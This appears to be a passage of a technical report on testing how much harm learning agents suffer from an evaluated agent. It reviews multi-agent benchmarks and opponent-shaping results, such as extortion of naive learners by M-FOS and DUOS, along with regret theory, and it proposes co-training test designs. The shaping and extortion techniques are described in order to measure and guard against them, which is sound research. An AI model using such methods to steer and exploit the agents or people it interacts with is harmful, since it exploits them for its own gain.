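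*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a card game. Agents that were closely matched head to head were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although each figure comes from a single training run. In both games, ordinary matches did not reveal a large difference in robustness.

Researchers can also use the score to track an agent's training. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which studies the bluffing game Liar's Poker, an opponent trained against an early version of an agent won about 1.0 per round, but about 0.25 against more advanced versions.

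A tester interested in harm can often learn more by calculating the co-player's exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the most that the co-player's expected payoff can fall below the value of the game, whatever the evaluated agent does. If the co-player is learning, the limit in each episode depends on its policy at the time. The naive learner that lost 0.20 per round to M-FOS must therefore have used policies exploitable by at least 0.20 on average. A learner that stayed closer to random play would have been safer, even against the same shaper.

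In other games, the separate incentives are more informative than their sum. The full cooperator in the table has an incentive of 0 with the extortioner and 1 with the permanent defector, so a learner in its place could reduce the harm from 3 to 2 with the defector but recover none of the 1.09 it loses with the extortioner. A tester who has only a frozen co-player can use that co-player's incentive to estimate how much of the measured harm would remain if it could learn. Swap regret extends the idea to a whole record of play and matters more for choosing the learners.

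## What benchmarks with fixed partner populations leave out

A tester calculates exploitability by searching for the opponent that does best against an agent. Most benchmarks for multi-agent learning instead place the agent with a set of fixed partners and average its rewards. A good score shows that the agent copes well with unfamiliar partners, but it gives little information about how those partners fare.

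### How Melting Pot scores an agent

The best-known example is Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. They have in mind problems like that of a company making self-driving cars, which doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. A test works like this:

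1. The organisers build a *substrate*, which is a game with its map, objects and rules but no players. In the substrate Clean Up, players eat berries that stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river.
2. The developer trains a group of agents on the substrate. These agents are the *focal population*, the ones under evaluation.
3. The organisers separately train other agents, called bots, which the focal agents never meet in training. The bots are the *background population*.
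4. The organisers fill some seats in the game from the focal population and the rest from the background population. The result is a *test scenario*.
5. The players play, and the score is the average total reward of the focal players, called the focal population's *per-capita return*.

With N seats, m of them focal, the score is

$$\bar R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

where R_i is the total reward of the player in seat i. The number c_i is 1 for a focal seat and 0 for a bot's seat, so the bots' rewards drop out of the sum.

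The focal agents outnumber the bots in *resident* scenarios and are the minority in *visitor* scenarios. A third type has no bots and fills every seat with a copy of the same focal agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

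Leibo and colleagues rescale each score so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is often an agent that moves at random, and the best is often an *exploiter*, which trains directly on the test scenario. But exploiters do badly in Commons Harvest Open because they maximise their own reward in a game that requires restraint, which is probably why the Advantage Alignment agents of Duque and colleagues could outscore the exploiter there.

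### The bots react but don't learn

Leibo and colleagues train the bots beforehand and keep their policies fixed during a test. Their definition of a scenario also relies on fixed policies, because it includes the bots' policies in the rules of the game. If the bots updated between episodes, the focal agents would be playing a different game each time.

Like other frozen co-players, the bots can still react within an episode, and the designers scripted some to respond to particular events. One Clean Up bot cleans only if other players are cleaning. A focal agent that never cleans will therefore lose this bot's help and may score lower. But the agent can only switch the bot between behaviours the designers gave it, and the effect ends with the episode.

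An episode in the first version of Melting Pot normally lasts 1,000 steps, about four times as many moves as a full Coin Game trial with M-FOS, the shaper of Lu and colleagues. A shaper can't steer Melting Pot's bots because they never update their policies, not because it has too few moves. The learner in the Coin Game updated its policy after each of 16 short episodes. Replacing the bots with learners that update between episodes wouldn't help if the test still lasted one episode, because it would end before the first update could affect play. A benchmark should state its length in co-player updates as well as in steps.

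### The bots' losses don't count

Agapiou and colleagues describe a game called Territory: Inside Out, in which five players claim walls by painting them. Once the paint dries, each wall gives its owner an average of 0.01 points per step. In one scenario, a single focal agent plays with four bots that claim moderate territories and mostly tolerate their neighbours. According to the scenario's description, the focal agent can do well by claiming a large territory.

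Suppose the agent holds 50 extra walls for 800 steps, which earns it 400 points. If nobody else would have claimed those walls, the bots lose nothing. If the bots would have held them all, they lose 400 points between them. The agent's score is the same in both cases.

Both Melting Pot papers acknowledge the problem and suggest also measuring the bots' average return, to catch side effects that don't affect the agents causing them. Leibo and colleagues report this measure in an appendix. On average, the bots earned more beside "prosocial" agents, which had trained to maximise the whole group's reward, than beside selfish ones, but the prosocial agents did worse overall on the main score. Agents that leave the bots with less therefore tend to place higher in the official ranking, though not in every game. In the cooking and chemistry games, the prosocial agents had trained poorly and were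 also bad partners.

The main results in *Melting Pot 2.0* are focal returns only. An appendix covers the bots' returns, but it leaves out zero-sum games, because the agents' effect on the bots there is negative by definition, and resident scenarios, because they have too few bots for a good sample. A bigger limitation is that the researchers rescale the bots' returns in the same way as the main scores, which shows which focal population was best for the bots but gives no baseline. If every focal population harmed the bots, the least harmful would still get the top score.

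### The mix of partners determines the average

A benchmark's average depends on how common each partner is, as with the extortioner's panel of frozen partners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in every possible match-up across four social dilemmas. It then simulated a population that started with equal shares of each model. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more became more common, while the models themselves stayed the same.

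In a public goods game where players could agree on payments to each other, the model Qwen-30B ranked second when all six models were equally common in the population, but fifth after their shares had shifted. The average payoff in repeated games also rose from 0.59 to 0.99, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. No model had learned anything, so a tester could have reported either average for the same six models by choosing different shares.

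An average can also hide the partners that fare worst. *PopGen* (2026) trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and reports each agent's worst result as well as its average. In two environments, including the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with two standard methods earned nothing with their worst partners. These are team rewards, so the partners earned nothing either.

### Opponents that advance on a schedule

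In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) designed a test halfway between fixed partners and live learners. Two simulated robots sumo wrestle, each trying to push the other out of the ring or knock it down. They meet for many rounds of one or more episodes each and can update their policies between rounds, a setup the researchers call an *iterated adaptation game*.

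In the main experiment, only the evaluated robot adapted during the test. The researchers had trained three opponents in advance by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing copies of itself, and saved a version of each opponent after every training iteration. The test began with version 700 and moved to a later version each round. The evaluated robot had three episodes per round to adapt, whereas the opponent had trained on 90 episodes per iteration, 30 times as many.

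Robots that had learned in advance how to adapt usually improved their win rates within about 100 episodes, while the win rates of the other methods often fell. These results are useful evidence of how well an agent copes with change, and every method faced the same sequence of opponents. Al-Shedivat and colleagues call these "learning opponents", but in this report's terms they are replayed opponents.

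The evaluated agent can't influence how a replayed co-player's policy changes, however realistic the recording is, because the co-player just loads its next saved version. A live naive learner's next policy depends partly on what the evaluated agent has just played. The sumo opponents' later versions reflect their training with copies of themselves, and would have been the same whatever the evaluated robot did.

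Replaying a recorded learner can overstate or understate harm. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, suppose a learner starts by always defecting and adjusts only its overall rate of cooperation, with a step size of 0.1. A tester records the learner training with tit-for-tat, where it cooperates fully from the sixth episode onwards. If the tester replays the first ten episodes against an agent that always defects, the co-player averages 0.25 per round. A live learner would keep defecting and earn 1. Against a baseline of mutual defection, the replay therefore shows a harm of 0.75 when the true harm is zero. Replay understates harm if the tester records the learner with a permanent defector and replays it against an extortioner, because the recorded learner never gives in to the extortion.

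Al-Shedivat and colleagues also ran a version in which both sides adapted to each other. They drew pairs from a population of 105 trained agents, had each pair play 100 rounds, and rated the agents by wins, losses and draws, so the ratings show only which agents tend to win.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Several newer benchmarks let agents adapt during the test, but most still score agents on their own success.

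Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) apply Melting Pot's method to language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In their contest, agents from 25 teams haggled over prices, organised strikes and negotiated alliances with unfamiliar players. The organisers designed some of these players to be, for example, naively altruistic or stubborn, and took others from the best entries. The software also calculates the co-players' scores, but the contest ranked agents by their own scores.

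In Agent Island, which Murphy (2026) modelled on the television show *Survivor*, seven language models talk in private, make speeches and vote each other out. Every player updates its memory after each elimination, and the eliminated players choose the winner from the last two. The co-players can therefore learn from how the evaluated agent treats them, and can punish it in the final vote. But the ratings are based only on who won each game, so they don't distinguish a betrayed player from one that played badly.

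Murphy's ratings assume that a model's skill is the same whoever its opponents are. But voting models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist made by their own company. Murphy notes that a model's skill may therefore depend on which other models are in the game.

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a long-running competition from 12 games and 1,920 programs that people had written for a university contest. An AI agent writes a program to play each game, studies the results and keeps revising its code. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached first place in six games. The human programs never change and their ratings stay fixed, so the competition tests how much an adapting agent can gain from opponents that can't respond.

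*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without co-players. The agents learn the hidden rules of 20 text games over five or ten attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most between its early and late attempts. A tester could likewise measure a co-player's improvement separately from its average payoff, which might look good even if the co-player was learning poorly.

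The newest of these benchmarks comes closest to measuring harm. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, put five language models in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. The same five play together five times, and each carries its own notes from one episode to the next. (Guo and colleagues call each play a "trial" and the whole series an "episode".)

| Benchmark | Who adapts | Over what span | Whose payoff counts |
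|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues | The evaluated agent and some co-players | One scenario | The evaluated agent's |
| CoopEval (repeated games), Tewolde and colleagues | All players, from a record of the last three rounds | One match, five rounds on average | Each model's own, with payoffs for every match-up |
| Agent Island, Murphy | All seven players | One game with five eliminations | The winner's |
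| AAArena, Yang and colleagues | The evaluated agent only | Up to 128 small matches and 16 full evaluations | The evaluated agent's best rating |
| Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues | The evaluated agent, with no co-players | Five or ten episodes | The evaluated agent's |
| OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues | All five players | Five episodes of up to 400 steps | Each player's own, in mixed teams and teams of copies |

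Carrying notes between episodes changed how the models behaved in ways a one-episode test would have missed. In Clean Up, fewer players did the cleaning as the episodes went on, because some agents noticed that others would do it. In Commons Harvest, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive longest in the second episode. From the third onwards, almost all of them concluded there was no point in saving apples for others to take.

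Guo and colleagues also compare each model's return in a team of its own copies with its return in a mixed team of five different models. This is the own-copy baseline with all four partners replaced at once. In the mixed Clean Up team, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and its return was far lower than among its own copies. The group's total did not reveal this loss, because the mixed team still collected more apples than any uniform team except the Claude Opus 5.5 team.

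The comparison shows that Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with these four partners, but not which of them was responsible. It also uses only three sampled versions of each game.

### The case for fixed partners

Fixed partners make a test easy to repeat. A researcher can run the same bots next year and know that any change in score comes from the new agent or from chance. Fixed partners also make results easier to compare, which is why Al-Shedivat and colleagues chose their scheduled opponents. Agapiou and colleagues supply standard evaluation scripts so that others can combine results from different papers. In Agent Island, by contrast, the pool of players changed over time as Murphy dropped models that were weak, unreliable or expensive.

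The other advantage of fixed partners is that they take less computation. Leibo and colleagues trained each of their agents for a billion steps, or a million episodes of 1,000 steps. Once a bot is trained, any number of agents can play it. A co-player that learned from scratch at the same pace would need another million episodes for each agent evaluated.

I find the argument from cost much stronger than the other two. A tester can publish a learner's starting weights, learning rule and random seeds as easily as a finished bot, so others can repeat the test with the same learner. Two evaluated agents would face different policies later in the test, but only because they had affected the learner differently, and a test for harm should measure those effects.

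### Cheap repairs

The cheapest repair is to publish what the partners earned, in the game's own points. The simulator already produces these rewards, so this needs no extra runs. To turn them into a measure of harm, the tester also needs a baseline, which could come from filling the focal seats with more bots from the background population. If B(f) is the bots' average return beside the focal population f, and B(g) is the return of the bots in the same seats when bots also fill the focal seats, then

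$$H=B(g)-B(f)$$

is the harm to the bots. This requires one extra set of episodes per scenario and no training. It would separate the two Territory agents described above, although it can't detect harm that depends on the partners learning.

Testers should also publish results for each partner separately, including the worst. Tewolde and colleagues publish the payoffs for every match-up, so readers can look up what a model's co-players earned and recalculate the average for the mix of partners they expect the model to meet.

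Benchmarks can also include partners that adapt within an episode. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents learned to extort a partner whose weights were fixed but who could work out a good response to its opponent during play. Such a partner is almost as easy to share and rerun as an ordinary bot, and a shaper can influence how it adapts. Episodes must be long enough for the partner to adapt and for the agent to exploit that adaptation. Measuring harm that builds up through changes to the partner's weights still requires full co-training.

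Benchmarks that already use several adapting players could replace one player at a time. In OpenSocialJax, a tester could give four seats to copies of Claude Opus 5.5 and the fifth to the evaluated agent, then compare the four copies' average return with the average in a team of five copies. Over enough runs, any consistent drop would be the evaluated agent's effect.

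## Choosing which learners to test with

A tester who replaces frozen partners with learners still has to choose which learners to use. Lu and colleagues trained their shaper, M-FOS, on the prisoner's dilemma, once with PPO and once with a genetic algorithm. In their game, each player scores −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The table shows the harm to two kinds of co-player, using a copy of the co-player as the baseline.

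| Training method for M-FOS | Naive learner's payoff | Harm to naive learner | LOLA agent's payoff | Harm to LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −2.14 | 0.16 | −1.02 | −0.07 |
| Genetic algorithm | −1.69 | −0.29 | −2.09 | 1.00 |

A tester who used only naive learners would find harm from the PPO version and a benefit from the other, and one who used only LOLA agents would find the opposite. Lu and colleagues trained a separate shaper for each opponent, so the two versions comprise four agents. But a tester who receives an unknown agent can't tell in advance which kind of learner it has learned to exploit.

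Theorists have worked out which kinds of learner an opponent can steer and how much it can gain by doing so. Testers can use these results to choose between learners.

### Regret, running totals and commitment

In this literature, the steering player is the *optimizer* and its co-player is the *learner*. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much an optimizer can earn if it knows how the learner learns. The answer depends on four definitions.

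A *no-regret* learner's external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the other player does. It may have some regret at any given time, but its regret per round shrinks towards zero. A standard example is multiplicative weights, which keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and picks each action with probability proportional to e^(step size × total).

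Multiplicative weights is also *mean-based*. In a game of T rounds, a mean-based learner plays an action with probability at most γ if that action's total payoff so far is more than γT below another's, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. The learner's behaviour depends almost entirely on these totals, so an optimizer that knows them can predict its next move and plan how to change it.

*Swap regret* is a stricter standard than external regret. If the learner played b_t in round t, the optimizer played a_t and u is the learner's payoff, then

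$$R_{\text{swap}}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(\pi(b_t),a_t)-u(b_t,a_t)\big]$$

where π is any rule that replaces each action with another, such as "wherever you played Right, play Mid". To calculate it, a tester sorts the rounds by the action the learner took, finds the best single replacement for each group, and adds up the gains. External regret allows only one replacement for the whole game.

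The *Stackelberg value* is the most the optimizer can earn by committing to one strategy, possibly a random mixture, when the learner plays a best response and ties are broken in the optimizer's favour. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing nearly the same mixture in every round. They assume the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. An optimizer needs no shaping to earn the Stackelberg value, so any lasting excess over it comes from steering the learning.

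### Top, then Bottom

Deng and colleagues give a game in which the excess is large. The optimizer chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the optimizer's payoff is listed first. For the learner's payoff at Top and Left, they use a small positive number, which is 0.02 here.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

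The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, which gives the optimizer 2. But if the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right, and always 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. The learner also gets 0 if the optimizer plays each row half the time and the learner replies with Right.

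Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The simplest mean-based learner always plays the action with the highest running total.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 10 |
| 501–510 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −10 |
| 511–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 980 | 0 |

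In the first half, Left builds a lead of 10 points over Right, while Mid falls to −500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within ten rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply, but it gains only one point per round and needs the entire second half to make up its deficit. Meanwhile, the optimizer earns 2 points per round and finishes with an average of 0.98.

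The learner's external regret is zero, because it earned 0 in total and no single action played throughout would have earned more. Mid and Right would also have earned 0, and Left would have earned −490. Its swap regret is 490, because replacing Right with Mid in the last 490 rounds would have gained it a point each time. Measuring only external regret would therefore miss an average loss of 0.49 per round.

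The learner averages 0, the same as in the Stackelberg outcome, so the harm relative to that baseline is zero, even though the optimizer gained nearly one point per round. If the baseline is instead a reference agent that always plays Bottom, the learner would have earned about 1 per round by playing Mid, so the harm is about 1.

Always choosing the action with the highest total payoff so far is generally a poor rule. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), a review of the field, gives a sequence of payoffs on which this rule earns nothing, while either of two fixed actions would have earned about half a point per round. Multiplicative weights avoids that failure by shifting gradually between actions, which also makes it harder to steer in a short test. With a step size of 0.1, a lead of 10 points makes Left only 2.7 times as likely as Right, and the optimizer loses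 2 points whenever the learner plays Right in the first half. By my calculation, the optimizer would average about 0.56 points per round over 1,000 rounds and about 0.97 over 100,000, so a tester needs a long run to see the full effect.

### When the optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner has no swap regret, if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has no external regret and only two actions.

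A no-swap-regret learner has low swap regret, so each action b it played was close to a best response to the optimizer's average behaviour in the rounds where it played b. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can get from a learner that best responds, so the optimizer can't have averaged much more than that in any of these groups of rounds, or overall.

As Hartline explains, such a learner escapes in the game above because it keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played each action. When it moves to Right, its record for Right starts empty. After one round against Bottom, that record shows −1 for Left, 1 for Mid and 0 for Right, so Mid immediately becomes attractive.

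With two actions, the only possible swaps are to play the first throughout, to play the second throughout, or to exchange them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so a learner with no external regret has no swap regret either.

In constant-sum games, every extra point the optimizer gains comes from the learner, so the learner's regret limits the optimizer's average excess per round, but the total excess can still grow. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study zero-sum games against a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. They show that, under certain conditions on the noise and the learner's response, an optimizer can secure a total excess that grows like the square root of the number of rounds, even when the learner sees noisy payoffs and reduces its step size over time. Random errors in a learner's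 estimates therefore don't guarantee its safety. But at that rate, the average gain per round halves when a test runs four times as long.

M-FOS won 0.20 per round from a naive learner in matching pennies, a zero-sum game with two actions. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the trial lasted only 100 episodes and the naive learner used gradient steps to adjust a policy with several probabilities, which doesn't guarantee low regret.

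Low swap regret is also necessary for protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a learner has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value allows. In that game, the learner's payoffs reproduce the sequence, and the optimizer receives half of whatever the learner would have gained by swapping. A learner that best responds never gains by swapping, so the Stackelberg value is at most 0, but the optimizer earns R/2 from this learner's mistakes. A learner with high swap regret in one test may therefore be exploitable in other games.

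These results limit how much more the optimizer can gain than it would by committing to a strategy. None of them guarantees the learner the payoff it would get from a fair partner, because commitment alone can leave the learner badly off.

### Learners that choose whole policies

No one can steer a no-regret learner in the prisoner's dilemma if it chooses between the two actions, cooperating and defecting, one round at a time and judges each choice against the recorded moves. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting in place of any cooperative move would have earned at least 1 more in that round. The learner's regret grows each time it cooperates, so it must end up defecting almost always, and an extortioner earns about 1 per round from it.

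Most learners in shaping experiments instead choose a policy for an entire episode. In that larger game, the optimizer also commits to a policy, and the Stackelberg value is much higher. A learner can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting, so the optimizer must let it earn at least that much. If the learner cooperates every round and the optimizer cooperates a third of the time, the learner averages 1 and the optimizer 4.33. An extortioner with a very high extortion factor comes close to these payoffs.

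Suppose a learner has just two policies, always defect and always cooperate, and picks one for each episode. Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, defecting earns the learner 1 and cooperating earns it 1.91. A no-regret learner soon settles on cooperation, with no external or swap regret, and the extortioner earns 3.73. The two-action theorem still holds, but its limit on the extortioner's payoff is now 4.33 instead of the one-round Stackelberg value of 1. A tester who compared 3.73 with the one-round value would wrongly blame the learner's algorithm.

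Swap regret, like external regret, depends on whether the tester compares moves or policies. A learner that always cooperates with tit-for-tat appears to lose 2 per round if the tester compares moves, but its swap regret over policies is close to zero. When the evaluated agent reacts within an episode, the tester should calculate swap regret over policies, replaying each alternative against the policy the agent used in that episode.

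Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against a *look-ahead best responder*, a co-player that had access to M-FOS's next policy and could take a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS still extorted it, averaging −0.71 per round, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation. If the responder cooperated fully, its own average was about −1.58, which is worse than mutual cooperation but better than mutual defection.

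In this payoff table, any co-player that best responds gets at least −2, and an optimizer that leaves it with −2 can earn at most −0.5. M-FOS's score of −0.71 is within that limit. Its score of −0.51 against the naive learner is also within the limit, but the naive learner fell to −2.14, less than it could have guaranteed itself. M-FOS would pass in both cases if the test only checked whether the shaper had beaten the Stackelberg value.

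Faster learning would help the naive learner, which falls below −2 only because it lags behind the shaper, but it wouldn't help the best responder, which loses because it accepts any terms better than mutual defection.

### Private information and groups of learners

A *Bayesian game* is one in which a player has private information, such as how much a buyer values the item on sale. Mansour and colleagues show that in some of these games an optimizer can average more than the Stackelberg value per round, even when the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each possible valuation.

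In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) find the condition that does work for two-player Bayesian games and for games in which players take several actions in sequence, such as poker, bargaining or a repeated prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. A learner is safe from this kind of steering exactly when its *profile swap regret* grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper gives efficient algorithms that achieve this, but proves that calculating the regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. A tester can therefore build a protected learner for such games more easily than check whether an existing one was protected.

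Protection can also fail when there are several learners. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider two no-swap-regret learners that each try to match the optimizer's choice of 0 or 1. The optimizer earns a point when the learners disagree with each other. If it draws every choice from the same distribution, chance runs push both learners the same way, and they agree more often than not. If it alternates strictly between 0 and 1, each learner keeps choosing either number with close to equal probability, and they disagree about half the time. The researchers prove an advantage of only roughly 0.00001 per round, but it persists however long the game lasts. They also construct learning algorithms that prevent it, though the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round.

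With more than one learner, the optimizer may be unable to secure even its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives a game where two no-regret learners can coordinate on either of two outcomes, worth 0 and 1 to the optimizer. They can stay at the outcome worth 0 forever, and nothing the optimizer plays will move them. A tester therefore can't infer what will happen to a group from tests on each learner alone, and needs a separate run with the whole group.

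### A panel of five learners

No single learner covers all these cases. The five below fail in different ways, so comparing their losses helps explain what the evaluated agent is doing.

| Learner | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Extortion, and exploitation of a learner that takes small steps |
| PPO | Whether the same harm occurs when the learner is a neural network that learns from samples of play |
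| Multiplicative weights | Steering that relies on out-of-date running totals, as in Top and Bottom |
| No-swap-regret control | Loss that remains when the learner corrects mistakes tied to particular actions |
| Learning-aware agent, such as LOLA | Harm to co-players that try to shape the evaluated agent |

The policy-gradient learner, which is the naive learner from earlier examples, is the easiest to analyse when something goes wrong, while PPO suits larger environments. If a loss appears with exact gradients but disappears with PPO, it may depend on the shaper predicting each update precisely.

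Multiplicative weights and the control work best as a matched pair. Hartline describes a standard construction by Blum and Mansour that builds a no-swap-regret learner from ordinary ones:

1. Create one copy of multiplicative weights for each action.
2. In each round, let every copy recommend a probability for each action.
3. Find a set of probabilities that stays the same whether the learner draws an action directly, or draws a copy and follows its recommendation.
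4. Draw an action from those probabilities.
5. Show each copy the round's payoffs, scaled by the probability of the action it is responsible for.

If the multiplicative weights learner and the control have the same actions and step size, they differ only in how they keep their records. If only the multiplicative weights learner loses, this suggests that the tested agent is steering it through its old totals. If both lose about equally, a fixed policy such as extortion is a more likely cause. In repeated games, both learners should choose from a short list of policies that includes always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat.

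In ordinary two-player games, one no-swap-regret learner is enough as a control. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) prove in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* that all no-swap-regret algorithms give an optimizer the same set of long-run outcomes to choose from. They also point out that a learner can sometimes benefit from being open to steering, for example in some contracts between an employer and a worker. The control may therefore earn less than multiplicative weights when paired with the same agent, even if the test is sound.

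The control's guarantee takes time to become useful. For a learner with k actions and payoffs that span a range h, the better of two bounds in Hartline's review puts swap regret after n rounds at no more than

$$2h\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{n}}$$

per round. In the Top and Bottom game, with three actions and a range of 2, this is 0.23 after 1,000 rounds and falls to 0.05 only after about 21,000. The learner may do better than the bound, so the tester should calculate its actual swap regret and report it with the payoff.

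A leader can gain a lot from a learner even when the learner's swap regret is very low. In another of Hartline's examples, the leader gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and the learner gets a small bonus if it plays Right against Up. All other payoffs are 0. If the bonus is 0.01, the Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner that tolerates a regret of 0.005 per round can keep playing Left while the leader plays Up half the time. The leader then gains 0.5 per round, which is 100 times what the learner loses.

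The own-copy baseline can fail for the learning-aware agent, as it does when two LOLA agents crash in Chicken. A look-ahead best responder is a useful sixth member if the tester can read the evaluated agent's policy before each episode. Comparing the best responder's loss with the policy-gradient learner's shows roughly how much of the harm comes from slow learning.

### Learning rates and starting policies

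Testers should run each learner at several learning rates. The learner that went from constant defection to full cooperation with the extortioner in 12 updates would need about 114 if its step size were 0.01 instead of 0.1, so a trial of 100 episodes would end before the extortion had taken full effect. A slow learner can look safe because the test was too short. A fast learner gives a shaper less time to exploit each out-of-date policy, but it also reaches full cooperation with the extortioner sooner.

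Starting policies alone can reverse a result. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a LOLA agent averages 0.87 per round against M-FOS when M-FOS has to start with a random policy, but −1.5 when M-FOS can choose its starting policy. LOLA tends to drive straight after its first update, which works well unless the other driver has already committed to driving straight. A tester should draw many starting policies for the learner, use the same draws with the evaluated agent and the baseline, and record the evaluated agent's starting policy.

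Small losses across the panel don't show that the learners are safe from every shaper. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best possible against a mean-based learner. This holds even if the optimizer knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. An evaluated agent may therefore do little damage because it failed to find a more profitable plan, and the tester has no efficient general method for finding that plan either. The panel measures only what this agent does to these learners, so a later version of the agent needs a new test.

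## Running a co-training test

In a co-training test, a learner keeps learning while it plays the evaluated agent, and the tester compares its payoff with what the same learner earns beside a reference partner. The steps are:

1. Fix the evaluated agent in the form in which people will use it, including its memory and any learning it does in use.
2. Choose a panel of learners and a main baseline.
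3. Set the rounds per episode, the episodes per trial and the learner's updates per episode.
4. Draw the learner's starting policies, and use the same draws with every partner.
5. Run the trials, with the learner updating from what happens in them.
6. Record both sides' payoffs in every episode, and save the learner's policy after every update.
7. Move the trained learners to new partners and keep recording.

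The tester should settle the first four steps before seeing any payoffs. With the saved policies, the tester can copy, freeze or retest the learner later without repeating the trial.

Shaping research already uses much of this procedure. Lu and colleagues report both players' payoffs over 100 learner updates, and Garcia Segura and colleagues run the same learner alongside a shaper and alongside a copy of itself. The extra pair of runs with frozen learners and the matched comparison in step 7 are proposals, not established practice.

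### Keep the agent's memory and learning rule

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called DUOS that shows why step 1 matters. DUOS plays a 20-round match of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. A second network, whose weights never change, then reads the record of the match and adjusts DUOS's policy for the next one. The second network's memory lasts for the whole trial of 50 matches.

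A naive learner averaged 0.90 per round when playing with DUOS, which averaged 3.96. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, but by the last match it was cooperating in 93% of rounds.

Lee and colleagues then ran a new trial in which they held DUOS's policy from the last match fixed from the start. The same learners, with the same starting policies, now averaged 1.15 and ended up cooperating in only 14% of rounds. A tester who received only that final policy would conclude that the learner stays above its guaranteed payoff, and would miss most of DUOS's effect on the learner.

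The tester should also give the agent only the information it will have when deployed. DUOS receives its own payoffs and both players' moves. M-FOS also relies on its co-player's exact probabilities of cooperating. If a deployed version would have to estimate those probabilities, a test that supplies them may overstate the harm.

### Four arms

A learner can lose because the evaluated agent exploits the learner's starting policy, or because of what the learner learns during the trial. To separate these causes, the tester runs four versions of the trial, called *arms*. The evaluated agent and the reference agent each play a live learner, and each also plays a frozen copy of that learner's starting policy.

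The payoffs in this example are invented. The learner has already trained elsewhere, and every number is its average payoff per round over the same episodes.

| Co-player | With the evaluated agent | With the reference agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live learner | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Frozen copy of its starting policy | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The total loss is 0.8. A test with frozen co-players would have found only 0.1, so the part that depends on learning is

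$$(2.0-1.2)-(2.0-1.9)=0.7$$

This part is negative when learning protects the co-player, as it does for a cooperator that meets a permanent defector.

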